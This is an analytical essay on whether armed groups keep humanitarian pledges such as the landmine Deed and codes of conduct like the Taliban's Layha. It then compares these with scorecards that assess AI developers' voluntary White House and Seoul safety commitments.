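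Destroying its mines probably helped the Polisario keep its pledge. If it had kept 20,000 of them in store until 2020, its commanders could have laid them within days. But a group that destroys its mines can still return to using them. Bongard and Somer point out that many armed groups have explosives and know how to make their own devices. In 2024, homemade mines caused 2,077 recorded casualties worldwide, more than factory-made anti-personnel mines did.

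The nature of the fighting may have mattered as much. Since the war resumed, the Polisario has mainly fired rockets and artillery at Morocco's long defensive wall, and Morocco has used drones. Mines may have been of little use to the Polisario in this kind of war, so the pledge's survival does not necessarily show that it would hold if they were more useful.

### The SPLM/A and the Taliban

The SPLM/A signed the Deed in 2001, during a civil war in Sudan that ended in 2005. Its pledge therefore had to last through only a few years of war, and the group had already given up mines before it signed. After South Sudan became independent in 2011, the SPLM/A formed its government, and the new state joined the Ottawa Treaty that year, replacing the pledge with a legal duty. Geneva Call had already noted in 2007 that former signatories in government were helping to bring states into the treaty and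 to carry it out.

The movement then split, and from December 2013 soldiers loyal to the president fought soldiers loyal to his former deputy. The treaty bound the government, but the opposition was a new armed group that had not signed the Deed. ICBL-CMC recorded no mine use in South Sudan or Sudan in 2024 and 2025. Even so, Geneva Call has had to adjust its work in South Sudan because fighters keep defecting from one group to another. A group's pledge is less reliable when its members may soon belong to another group. Four groups there signed new declarations in 2025.

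The Taliban moved away from restraint. They condemned landmines in 1998, when they governed most of Afghanistan. Their declaration gave no outsider the right to inspect anything, and it probably put them at little military disadvantage, since they were advancing and their opponents needed mines more for defence. After a US-led invasion removed them from power in 2001, they became insurgents against a much stronger enemy, and bombs set off by their victims became one of their main weapons. Bongard and Somer cite confirmed use of anti-personnel mines by armed groups in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011.

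The Taliban returned to power in 2021, and Afghanistan is not on ICBL-CMC's lists of countries where governments or armed groups used mines in 2024 and 2025. The Taliban condemned mines when they were first in power, used them as insurgents, and apparently stopped after regaining power. Military need explains this better than the 1998 declaration does.

### The FARC, which refused to sign

The FARC in Colombia are a useful comparison because they never signed the Deed. Bongard and Somer say the FARC and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka were probably the heaviest users of mines and homemade explosive devices among armed groups. Giving up mines during the war would have removed one of the FARC's main defences against the army.

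That loss became smaller as the war wound down. The FARC began demining in 2015, during the peace talks, as part of an exchange in which the government also took on obligations. Under the Deed, by contrast, the FARC would have had to give up landmines while the army kept fighting. The FARC signed a peace agreement in 2016 and disarmed in 2017.

Some FARC fighters rejected the agreement, and others later took up arms again. ICBL-CMC reports that armed groups in Colombia were still using mines in 2024 and 2025 and had made their own in recent years. Several groups are active in Colombia, so this countrywide finding does not show how many of the mines came from former FARC units. The peace agreement ended mine use by the organisation that signed it, but not in the country as a whole.

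### When pledges fail

| Armed group | Pledge | What made restraint more costly | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILF | Mines, 2000 | Collapse of a territorial deal, 2008 | Probable isolated use, then stricter internal rules |
| YPG | Children, 2014 | War with Islamic State | Released 149 children, then recruited more |
| Polisario | Mines, 2005 | End of the ceasefire, 2020 | No substantiated mine use |
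| SPLM/A | Mines, 2001 | Little before peace in 2005 | Joined the treaty as a government, then split |
| Taliban | Mines, 1998 | Loss of power, 2001 | Widespread use of victim-activated bombs |
| FARC | None before the peace talks | Not applicable | Demining from 2015, mine use by others continued |

Renewed fighting is the most common threat to a pledge. Allegations against the MILF multiplied when its territorial deal collapsed, and the YPG went back to recruiting children when it came under attack. But war did not end the Polisario's restraint, so the outcome also depends on whether the group's particular war requires what it gave up, and how quickly the group can get it back. The Polisario had destroyed its mines and had little use for new ones, while the YPG needed fighters and could always find teenagers willing to join.

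When an armed group splits, its pledge can fail to protect people even if the signatory keeps it. Suppose a group of 1,000 fighters signs the Deed, and 200 of them later leave and start laying mines. A monitor would report that the signatory had fully complied, but a villager living near the breakaway faction would be in as much danger as if the group had never signed. The BIFF is the clearest example. A split may even improve the signatory's record, because the people who leave are often those who objected to the leadership's compromises and may be the least willing to comply.

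None of the six cases shows a new leader cancelling a predecessor's promise while everything else stayed the same. The SPLM/A gained a state and the Taliban lost one, which changed the position of the whole organisation in each case. By 2012, 19 of the 41 signatories of the landmine Deed had dissolved, stopped fighting or become part of a government, so the question of whether they would keep their pledge as armed groups no longer applied.

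It is harder to date when a group loses its audience than when it launches an offensive or splits. The MILF kept its audience after 2008 because it still wanted an agreement with the government. Murad said that earlier commitments had given the MILF an image of respect for international law. After 2001, the Taliban were fighting the governments that might have rewarded their restraint.

The audience for a pledge can also lose its authority. Five European states are leaving the mine ban, and the United States announced transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Geneva Call warns that when states ignore humanitarian law, armed groups have more reason to contest it. A commander under pressure to use mines again can now point to governments that also decided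 they needed them.

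## What studies inside armed groups show about turning promises into conduct

Every signatory depends on its fighters to keep the promise its leaders made. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) was dealing with this problem when it wrote its mine ban into General Order No. 3. Leaders may have too little control over scattered units to enforce a rule, or they may not want anyone to obey it.

A former corporal in PARECO, an armed group in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said the group punished fighters severely for stealing on their own initiative, but much more harshly for refusing a commander's order to steal (Bangerter 2012, *Internal Control*). PARECO had enough discipline to enforce a ban on theft, but its commanders used that discipline to make fighters steal.

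The political scientist Amelia Hoover Green, whose research includes El Salvador's civil war, describes a difficulty that even well-meaning leaders face. An armed group needs fighters "who unhesitatingly employ violence", but it also needs some control over that violence (quoted in Mehrl, 2021, *The Effect of Child Soldiers on Rebel Violence against Civilians*). Training that removes a recruit's reluctance to kill can also make the recruit harder to restrain.

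### What leaders mean by a rule

Fighters cannot carry out a promise reliably if their leaders understand it differently from outsiders. Jo and Niehaus looked for such differences in Geneva Call's archive of pledges.

Of the 121 entries that adapted humanitarian rules to local circumstances, 80 also appealed to general principles, so most of these leaders knew the standard they were changing. The MILF, for example, defended giving people under 18 minor tasks such as fetching water, arguing that Islamic custom treats 15-year-olds as adults. A group that reasons this way can sincerely promise not to use children and still have 16-year-olds in its camps.

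Jo and Niehaus also found a strategic purpose in 126 of the 277 entries that appealed to general principles, which they take as a sign of ulterior motives. But their strategic category includes documents meant to discipline a group's own fighters, as well as those meant to win foreign support or embarrass the government. A leader who invokes humanitarian law to stop looting has a strategic purpose and is also doing what the promise requires. The documents show only what leaders chose to publish, not what ordinary fighters understood.

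### The same code in Sierra Leone and Nepal

Bangerter found that more than 30 armed groups had used codes of conduct, and compared two that adopted the same one, the Revolutionary United Front (RUF) in Sierra Leone and the Maoist People's Liberation Army in Nepal. Each fought for about ten years under the "Three Main Rules of Discipline and Eight Points for Attention", which Chinese communist forces completed in 1947. Under these rules, fighters must obey orders and pay for damage, and must not take even a needle or thread from the people, mistreat captives or take "liberties with women".

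Sierra Leone's truth commission attributed 60.5% of the 40,242 violations it identified to the RUF. In Nepal, the National Human Rights Commission received 197 complaints against the Maoists in 2004 and 747 against state forces. The true gap may be smaller, because complaints are not proven violations and investigators had trouble reaching Maoist areas. But the Maoists rarely faced accusations of sexual violence and generally treated captured soldiers with restraint.

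| | RUF | Nepal's Maoists |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching the rules | Many former fighters did not know the code existed | Political officers explained the rules at every level |
| Orders | Commanders ordered looting and amputations | Briefings before attacks covered prisoners and private property |
| Training | Instructors encouraged contempt for the weak | Lessons explained the purpose of the war |
| Punishment | Harsh for disobedience, selective for abuse of civilians | Expulsion of those responsible for a 2005 bus bombing, according to the group's leader |
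| Taking goods | Fighters looted | A civil administration collected compulsory taxes |

In 1998, RUF leaders told retreating fighters to loot instead of receiving wages, in what became known as Operation Pay Yourself. In one survey, more than 70% of former RUF fighters said that valuable loot went to their commander, was shared with the commander or was sent to higher ranks outside the unit, so officers profited from the looting they were supposed to punish. The RUF had military police and several reporting systems, but only the high command could order serious punishment, and it had ordered much of the abuse.

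The Maoists had a better record but still committed serious abuses. They killed people they accused of informing, which their code did not clearly forbid because it protected "the people" rather than all civilians. They taxed villagers who could not safely refuse. They also recruited children, which the code does not mention. A group can follow its own rules fairly well and still violate international humanitarian law.

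Bangerter concludes that a code works best if it is short, clear and relevant to what fighters do, and if they regard it as their own. The Chin National Front in Myanmar, for example, left out parts of the Geneva Conventions that had no bearing on its war, because it feared that fighters would ignore a long text. Commanders also have to obey the code and enforce it. If they do, Bangerter argues, it hardly matters whether they believe in humanitarian principles or only want to win. That may be true while restraint helps them win, but commanders who only want to win may abandon the code when it stops helping.

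### Three editions of the Taliban's Layha

The Taliban issued their code, the Layha, in 2006 and revised it in 2009 and 2010. Clark (2011) explains in *The Layha* that corruption and abuse were damaging the Taliban's view of themselves as a movement that brought security and justice. The leaders also wanted to frighten Afghans out of helping the government, but too much brutality would turn people against the Taliban.

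The Taliban's code of conduct grew from 30 articles in its first edition to 85 in its third, *The Layha [Code of Conduct] For Mujahids*, which they published in May 2010 as the Islamic Emirate of Afghanistan, their name for their state. Several rules became more restrictive between those editions.

| Subject | 2006 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers and schools | Beat and eventually kill defiant teachers, burn schools | Orders dropped | Orders still absent |
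| Forced confessions | No rule | Not credible | Invalid |
| Suicide attacks | No limit to protect civilians | Avoid civilian casualties | Important targets only, more care for civilians, approval from above |
| Pictures of executions | No ban | Banned | Banned |

Clark thinks the need for local support contributed to some of these changes. Jo and Niehaus add that by 2009 the Taliban expected to govern and wanted to look like a legitimate authority. Burning schools had been useful for weakening the state, but it became a liability once the Taliban hoped to govern.

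The rules on executions became looser in one respect. Under the 2009 edition, as translated in Frontline, nobody could execute a captured enemy without approval from the supreme leader or his deputy. The 2010 edition let a provincial judge, or the governor if the province had no judge, decide the fate of captured Afghan soldiers and officials. Decisions about captured foreign soldiers were still reserved for the supreme leader and his deputy.

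*Analysing the new Taliban Code of Conduct (Layeha)* (Johnson and DuPee, 2012) links many of the 2010 changes to the arrest and killing of senior Taliban. The arrests could well have mattered, since the deputy leader was in detention by then and could not approve anything. But the killings it cites took place between May and August 2010, mostly too late to influence a code dated 29 May.

Unlike the Taliban's 1998 condemnation of landmines, the Layha included a procedure for dealing with offenders. Commanders had to do everything possible to avoid killing civilians, and anyone careless could be punished. If an ordinary fighter repeatedly broke the rules, a provincial commission investigated and could expel him with the governor's agreement. Cases against squad leaders and district chiefs went to a military commission, which was to advise and warn them before the leadership considered disarming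 or expelling them. Commission members could not attend meetings about complaints against themselves.

The Taliban could punish officers, but only after warnings, and an officer who repented could return to duty. Victims depended on the Taliban to investigate its own members. Clark found that civilians often struggled to get redress and that commanders controlled abuse inconsistently.

The Layha also required some of the killing that humanitarian law forbids, so a Taliban fighter who killed a civilian could be obeying both his commander and the code. Fighters were to kill contractors who built bases or recruited workers for foreign forces, and drivers they caught carrying supplies for those forces. *The Layha for the Mujahideen* (Munir 2011) finds that some rules ignore the distinction between fighters and civilians, and that others introduce punishments for captives that have no precedent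 in Islamic military history.

Conduct often fell short even of these rules. The code banned cutting off ears, noses and lips, but Johnson and DuPee report that some Taliban continued to mutilate people. Clark describes forced taxes, which the code also banned, and attacks that killed dozens of civilians. But the Taliban also replaced their governor in Sangin district several times in one year because of brutality. These cases do not show whether mutilation became rarer after the ban, and Bangerter considers a decline in violations over time a better test of a code than their absence.

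Some fighters may never have heard the full rules. One of Clark's sources, whom Bangerter quotes, said senior Taliban explained the Layha to mid-level commanders, who passed it down to men who often could not read, and that it changed a lot along the way. The 2009 and 2010 editions had six short rules for all members on the back cover. Bangerter regards these as the Taliban's real code of conduct and the rest as instructions for running the organisation.

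The Layha, the Taliban's own code of conduct, gave outsiders a standard that the Taliban could not dismiss as foreign. In mid-2010 the United Nations mission in Afghanistan reported that insurgents caused most civilian casualties, and criticised the Taliban for violating their code. The Taliban indignantly denied the charge, but also proposed a joint commission on civilian casualties. In 2017 and 2018 they issued new guidelines for a different audience. According to the Middle East Institute (2019), they and two other jihadist groups wanted to distance themselves from Islamic State's brutality.

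### The National Resistance Army's code

Yoweri Museveni, who led the National Resistance Army (NRA) and later became president of Uganda, drafted its code of conduct on a visit to London. The NRA adopted it around the end of 1981, after meetings at which its leaders criticised abuses by their own side. The code banned killing civilians or prisoners, and it banned alcohol until the war was over. Fighters had to pay promptly in cash for anything they took, even sugar cane, and offer medical treatment to people living near their units.

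The NRA's code contained no list of civilians to kill. It also treated an officer's tolerance of abuse as an offence in itself. Officers could not overlook wrongs to gain popularity, and the code condemned "liberalism", which meant knowing what was right but being too weak to insist on it. The Taliban also expected superiors to correct offenders, but the NRA recognised that a superior might fail to do so because he wanted the fighters to like him.

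Bangerter describes the NRA's text as a mixture of a code of conduct and a disciplinary code because it combined general rules with penalties. He credits it with improving the group's organisation as well as its behaviour. However, much of the evidence comes from the memoir of Museveni, who won the war and has reason to describe his army as disciplined.

### Political education

Punishment works only when someone finds the offender. Hoover Green therefore emphasises political education, formal teaching that explains what a war is for and connects that purpose to rules of behaviour. Such teaching may restrain fighters even when no officer is present.

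El Salvador offers some support for this idea. The Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN) taught its fighters to read as part of their training, and it prepared militias to protect civilians in its territory. Only 5% of the more than 22,000 complaints to the country's truth commission concerned the FMLN. The group also sought political support and punished offenders, so it is hard to say how much of its restraint came from teaching.

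A newer dataset lets researchers compare more groups. The Socialisation and Political Education in Rebel Groups project (SOPERG) covers armed groups in African civil wars between 1989 and 2021 and includes expert survey responses. Freiberg's *From Books to Bullets* reports the first results.

| Form of political education | Share of groups |
|---|---|
| Speeches by leaders | 93% |
| Compulsory meetings | 65% |
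| Leaflets or books | 53% |
| Compulsory classes | 53% |

Almost every group gave speeches, so speeches don't explain much about why some groups were more restrained than others. Classes are more informative because they take time, teachers and a safe place to meet. About 34% of the groups kept their political education steady throughout their existence. Another 46% changed it, so researchers can study those groups before and after the change.

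Freiberg's main example is the RUF, whose political education was frequent from 1991 to 1996 and less frequent from 1997 to 2002. Reports of sexual violence by its members increased as the teaching declined. But one of the experts attributed the decline in teaching to the RUF's growing cooperation with renegade soldiers. That alliance could have increased sexual violence directly, by bringing in undisciplined men or extending the fighting to new areas. The results are exploratory, and one case is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

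What a group teaches may matter more than how often it teaches. Even in the early years, RUF instructors taught that civilians who did not support the revolution were enemies. More frequent classes like these could have made fighters more dangerous, but a measure of frequency would count them as more political education.

The effects of teaching can also fade. Mehrl cites research by the political scientist Devorah Manekin suggesting that fighters who start out opposed to violence can lose that restraint after long periods of power over civilians. Rapid recruitment similarly weakens restraint across a whole organisation. Nepal's Maoists kept the same rules as they expanded from three divisions to seven in 2005 and as thousands joined their youth league after the 2006 peace agreement. In 2008 their leader, known as Prachanda, admitted that the party had failed to control the league.

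### Groups without a firm chain of command

Codes, courts and classes all depend on leaders being able to reach their fighters. Terry and McQuinn (2018), in *Behind the scenes*, note that more armed groups had emerged in the previous seven years than in the previous seven decades, and that many had loose command structures and shifting alliances. The ICRC had been used to dealing with commanders who had direct control and clear codes.

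*The Roots of Restraint in War*, an ICRC report written mainly by Terry and McQuinn, combines two years of work by six scholars. It uses eight case studies in five countries to compare the formal and informal rules that influence fighters in different kinds of organisation. In a centralised group, leaders can issue an order and expect it to pass down the ranks. In a decentralised group, or one embedded in a community, fighters also answer to people who hold no rank in the group.

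The ICRC found that the more decentralised a group is, the more of the influences on its fighters come from outside, though observers often assume these fighters are simply out of control. Swissinfo lists religious leaders, local businesses and welfare providers among the possible influences. Humanitarian organisations therefore have more people to approach, but any single promise is less valuable. If a local preacher and a cattle trader have more influence over the fighters than the commander who signs a pledge, their agreement may matter more than the commander's. Their influence also shifts with events, so an arrangement that works this year may not work next year.

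Centralised groups can also use communities to check fighters' conduct. Maoist groups often publicise their rules so that villagers can report violations. The Taliban's Layha required an imam and two village elders to accompany any house search, although villagers who feared the group might have hesitated to object.

Mehrl's study suggests that civilian support can change how a group trains even its most impressionable recruits. He argues that children absorb a group's norms more readily than adults, whether those norms encourage or restrain violence. Using data on deliberate killings of civilians up to 2010, he found that child soldiers were associated with more than 50 additional civilian deaths in groups without civilian support, but he found no clear effect in groups with it. But support may partly result from restraint, since people are more willing to help a group that has not attacked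 them. Communities can also encourage violence, particularly against a rival community, so a group's dependence on them protects some civilians better than others.

### Would disciplined groups have shown restraint anyway?

All this evidence may reflect only a selection effect, since leaders who want restraint are also more likely to write rules, train fighters and punish offenders. The same doubt applies to the statistical link between internal rules and fewer civilian deaths.

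Discipline alone does not explain restraint well. The Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda kept tight control over its fighters and committed atrocities, and the RUF beat or killed junior fighters for disobedience. Both groups could enforce rules when their leaders wanted to. A stronger objection is that leaders' intentions explain both a group's code and its conduct. This fits Nepal, where five years before the war began, the Maoists had already chosen a long-term strategy that emphasized popular support.

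Comparing one group before and after a change is a better test than comparing different groups, because the leaders and their general aims stay the same. In 2001 Nepal's Maoists created a regular army with a clearer chain of command, and the civilian share of their victims fell. But the government also sent its army into the war that year, which gave the Maoists many more soldiers to attack. If they had killed 50 civilians and 50 police officers one year, then 50 civilians and 150 police officers and soldiers the next, the civilian share would have fallen from 50% to 25% with no change in the number of civilians killed.

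The example of the youth league is more persuasive. Prachanda still led the party and repeatedly promised to control the league, but its members remained violent. He may have been less sincere than he claimed, but if he meant what he said, the failure suggests that good intentions are not enough without officers to supervise recruits and time to train them. The NRA's experience also weakens the claim that only groups already well organised can benefit from a code, since its leaders wrote theirs in response to abuses.

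Interviews cannot establish how much difference a code made, because nobody can observe how the same fighters would have behaved without one. They are better evidence of how rules reached fighters, what officers punished and what people believed they were allowed to do. Even on these subjects, interviewees often have something to gain from their answers. A former corporal can reduce his guilt by saying a commander ordered him to steal. In one study, 87% of former RUF fighters said they had been abducted, and many probably were, but claiming abduction was also safer than admitting they had volunteered. Interviewers miss the dead, and may miss fighters who deserted or who fear prosecution.

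Violence is also hard to attribute. Bangerter notes that RUF fighters sometimes attacked in government uniforms, and that both sides in Nepal impersonated each other. Witnesses can therefore honestly blame the wrong group, and the group responsible can plausibly deny what it did.

An interview is more useful if it leads to something others can check. After the 2005 bus bombing in Nepal, which killed nearly 40 civilians, Prachanda told the BBC that the party had expelled those responsible. He also said it had given the United Nations a report on who they were, what they had done and how the party had punished them.

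## What scorecards show about AI developers' promises

The two joint pledges that AI developers made in 2023 and 2024 gave outsiders no right to inspect anything, so anyone checking whether the companies kept them has to rely mostly on what the companies publish. To make a scorecard, the scorer splits a promise into separate points, looks for evidence on each one and adds up the scores.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

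In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to check that their products were safe before release, to secure their models and to earn the public's trust. They intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The three-page text did not explain how to tell whether a company had done enough.

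The July version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model already released. A company well behind the leaders could have signed it without taking on any duties. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one, so weaker developers also took on duties.

Nine of the sixteen White House signatories also signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. The other seven Seoul signatories included Zhipu, xAI, Samsung and Mistral. The White House text mostly lists activities, such as testing models and sharing information, and a company can always claim to have done some of each. The Seoul text requires each company to publish a safety framework, and outsiders can easily see whether it has done so.

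The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reviewed the Seoul signatories in February 2025 and concluded that they had fallen short of their commitments. In its announcement, Jimmy Pham warned against letting companies gain a better reputation from safety promises they do not keep. Cheats in the landmine signing game benefit in the same way.

### Thirty indicators for sixteen companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies that signed the commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and gave each company a 1 or 0 on every indicator. They counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. A 0 means they did not find sufficient evidence that the company had met the indicator,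 which does not establish a breach.

One indicator measures whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with misuse of its products. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team in its documents and indicate that the team had adequate resources, authority to act on risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection passed. They described safety assessments before launch and teams with the authority to block malicious users. OpenAI, which had the highest total score, failed this indicator.

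Two members of the research team separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (76%). Wang and colleagues call this substantial, but about half of the final scores were 1s, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The whole team discussed the other 117 until it reached agreement. Much of the initial disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments.

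OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with four (13.3%). The average was 53.3% and the median 50.0%. (The individual scores printed in the paper average slightly less, apparently because it gives Adobe 36.7% where the group averages require 50%.)

| Commitment | What the companies' documents showed |
|---|---|
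| Test models by trying to make them misbehave (red-teaming) | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk named in the pledge |
| Share information about risks | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving a US government institute access to their models |
| Protect model weights | Average of 17%, with 11 companies on zero |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Average of 34%, with eight companies on zero |
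| Label AI-generated images and sound | Average of 92%, but half of the companies made no such models |
| Report publicly on capabilities and safety | All 16 reported capabilities |
| Research risks to society | Only two showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Use AI for society's greatest challenges | None showed support for helping citizens understand AI |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each met two of the three indicators for protecting them, and Amazon and Google each met one. The total was 8 of a possible 48 points, or 17%, although one passage in the paper gives the average as 22.9%.

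The highest average is misleading because eight companies that made no image or audio models still received full marks, worth four points, for the commitment to label their output. If one of them had 11 points in total, leaving out that commitment would lower its score from 37% to 27%.

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. Few documented how they protected their models' weights, and that protection costs money and is hard to show to customers. This pattern would appear if companies kept the promises that cost them least. It would also appear if they kept the details of their defences secret because publishing them could help a thief.

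### Early signatories and forum members

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association concerned with the safety of the most advanced models, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

These are almost the same finding, because all six forum members were among the seven July signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average. One company is too few to draw a firm conclusion from, but the scores provide no evidence that signing early made a difference apart from forum membership.

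Membership also raised scores directly. One indicator is whether a company takes part in a forum that shares information about risks. Seven companies met it, largely through the Frontier Model Forum, but it adds only 3.3 percentage points to a company's score, about a tenth of the gap.

Most of the remaining difference may be a selection effect. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better, since both groups of signatories had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the scoring. The original text named several of those companies' models as its point of reference. Some other signatories largely do not develop models, so they had little to do or document to keep a promise to protect model weights.

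The forum may still have helped. It publishes technical reports partly intended to help companies comply with voluntary commitments, and regular contact with competitors could make it embarrassing to do nothing. To separate this influence from selection, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed and have comparable scores for companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, so their results show which signatories could document their conduct but not whether the pledge changed it.

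### The July 2026 review

On 7 July 2026 the American radio programme Here & Now discussed a Future of Life Institute review that found leading developers were weakening their safety commitments (WBUR, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is a scorecard that first appeared in November 2024 and now comes out twice a year. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

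The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that two of the four made a pause depend on what their competitors do. The reviewers also noted that all four had once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anyone can check both findings without relying on the grades by comparing each company's old policy with its new one.

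The grades involve more judgment. In the table, "existential safety" covers companies' plans for keeping very advanced AI under human control.

| Company | Overall grade and score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Signed in Seoul | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | Yes, as Google | Yes |
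| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | Yes, as Zhipu | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | No | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | Yes | No |

Small differences in judgment can change a letter grade. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C in this one, with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If one of the seven reviewers had graded it one step higher in every area, its average would have risen by about 0.04, enough to keep the C+.

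The index includes companies that did not sign in Seoul, so it allows a rough comparison between signatories and non-signatories, which the White House scores do not. The seven signatories average 1.45 and the two non-signatories 0.67. But both non-signatories are Chinese, and the only Chinese signatory, Z.ai, scored almost exactly the same as Alibaba, which did not sign. Mistral signed and came last. With so few companies, the signatories' higher average may only reflect three large American developers that were already ahead.

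The index's reviewers also judge each company against an absolute standard, whatever it has promised, so the grades don't measure whether companies keep their promises. Mistral and DeepSeek both received an F for safety frameworks, but only Mistral had promised to publish one. Two years after Seoul, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full framework, and it reported that Z.ai had none. Z.ai still received a D-, which the institute attributes largely to Chinese regulation.

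Even the published frameworks often leave unclear who could enforce them. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the internal group that advises them on safety. Reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without its executives' agreement. They found no procedure at xAI that linked crossing a danger threshold to a release decision.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. A panel with other views might have been more generous, particularly about existential safety, where reviewers called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". The choice of reviewers would matter less for the finding on pause pledges, which rests on published texts.

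Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who release their models openly. It argued that businesses using such models can build in the safety controls their circumstances require, and that it is risky to let a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. This is a reasonable objection to some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral had still not published the full framework it promised in Seoul.

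The institute says it wants to put reputational pressure on companies. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already influencing internal discussions and that more than half of the companies had answered it, after almost no interest at first. This is the institute's own account of its influence, and answering a survey is much easier than pausing work on a model.

Some independent evidence suggests that scorecards reach people who might put pressure on companies. Wang and colleagues cite a study of the Corporate Accountability Index, which has scored technology and telecommunications companies since 2015. The study drew on internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use. Scorecards may therefore increase the pressure on companies that break a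 promise, provided they measure the promise accurately.

### What companies said when the administration changed

President Biden's administration obtained the White House commitments and said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities. In January 2025 Donald Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The companies' commitments stayed formally in place, but any company that had kept them mainly for fear of the Biden administration's disapproval now had less reason to do so.

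The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to signatories on 18 December 2024. It asked each signatory to describe, preferably point by point, what it had done to meet the commitments. Google replied on 17 January, three days before the inauguration, and listed its actions under each commitment.

Amazon replied eight days after the inauguration. Schrantz (2025) wrote that the company continued to invest in safety "in line with those commitments" and mentioned red-teaming, industry partnerships and labels for AI-generated content. Schrantz did not go through the commitments one by one or mention protecting model weights.

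Amazon's answer confirms its 2023 pledge to some extent, since it linked the company's current work to the pledge after the change of president. Google's answer can't be read that way because of its date. The Brennan Center asked about progress, not future intentions, so a company could answer fully without promising to continue. A signatory that said nothing may have carried on as before or quietly dropped the parts it found expensive.

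### Silence and publication as evidence

A company can do what it promised without publishing proof. Only Anthropic earned the point for having a programme to detect insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or leak a model. But if ten of the sixteen companies had such a programme, and each had a 10% chance of describing it in public, one company would earn the point on average. The score is therefore compatible with either one company or ten having a programme.

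Asking a company directly does not always produce the missing details. In its reply to the Brennan Center, Google addressed the commitment on model weights by describing its central security teams, its security framework and a new industry coalition. It did not mention insider threats or say who could access the weights, two of the three things Wang and colleagues looked for, so the reply would give a scorer no new reason to award those points.

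Companies can also earn points for conduct that falls short of the promise. Wang and colleagues credited Meta with protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The pledge did not define what protecting children required, so they rewarded constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them.

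OpenAI received every point for red-teaming. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the pledge, cites a Washington Post report that the company had rushed through internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower said that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. On a yes-or-no indicator, a week of testing receives the same score as several months of it.

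Assessors differed over OpenAI's scheme to reward people for reporting flaws. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed developers' safety work, told Transformer that the scheme excluded problems with OpenAI's models, contrary to the commitment. He added that the commitment's wording was so vague that even a scheme with many exclusions arguably complied. Wang and colleagues, using documents up to the end of 2024, gave OpenAI the point because the scheme included its AI systems. OpenAI may have changed the scheme between the two assessments, or Wang and colleagues may have applied a looser standard than Stein-Perlman.

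Scoring by disclosure works best where the company promised to disclose something. Of the eight White House commitments, only the one on public reporting required disclosure, so a company breaks it by not reporting. OpenAI missed two of the seven indicators for that commitment, on reporting its models' limitations and suitable uses. These two gaps are better evidence of a broken promise than the eleven zeros on model weights. Seoul signatories' missing frameworks are equally solid evidence, because the signatories had promised to publish them.

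The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard that Wang and colleagues based their method on, avoids part of the problem by measuring only transparency. Its 100 indicators cover what developers disclose about the data and computing power behind a model, its capabilities and risks, and how people use it. A developer can score well by publishing bad news about its models, so a high score is not evidence that they are safe.

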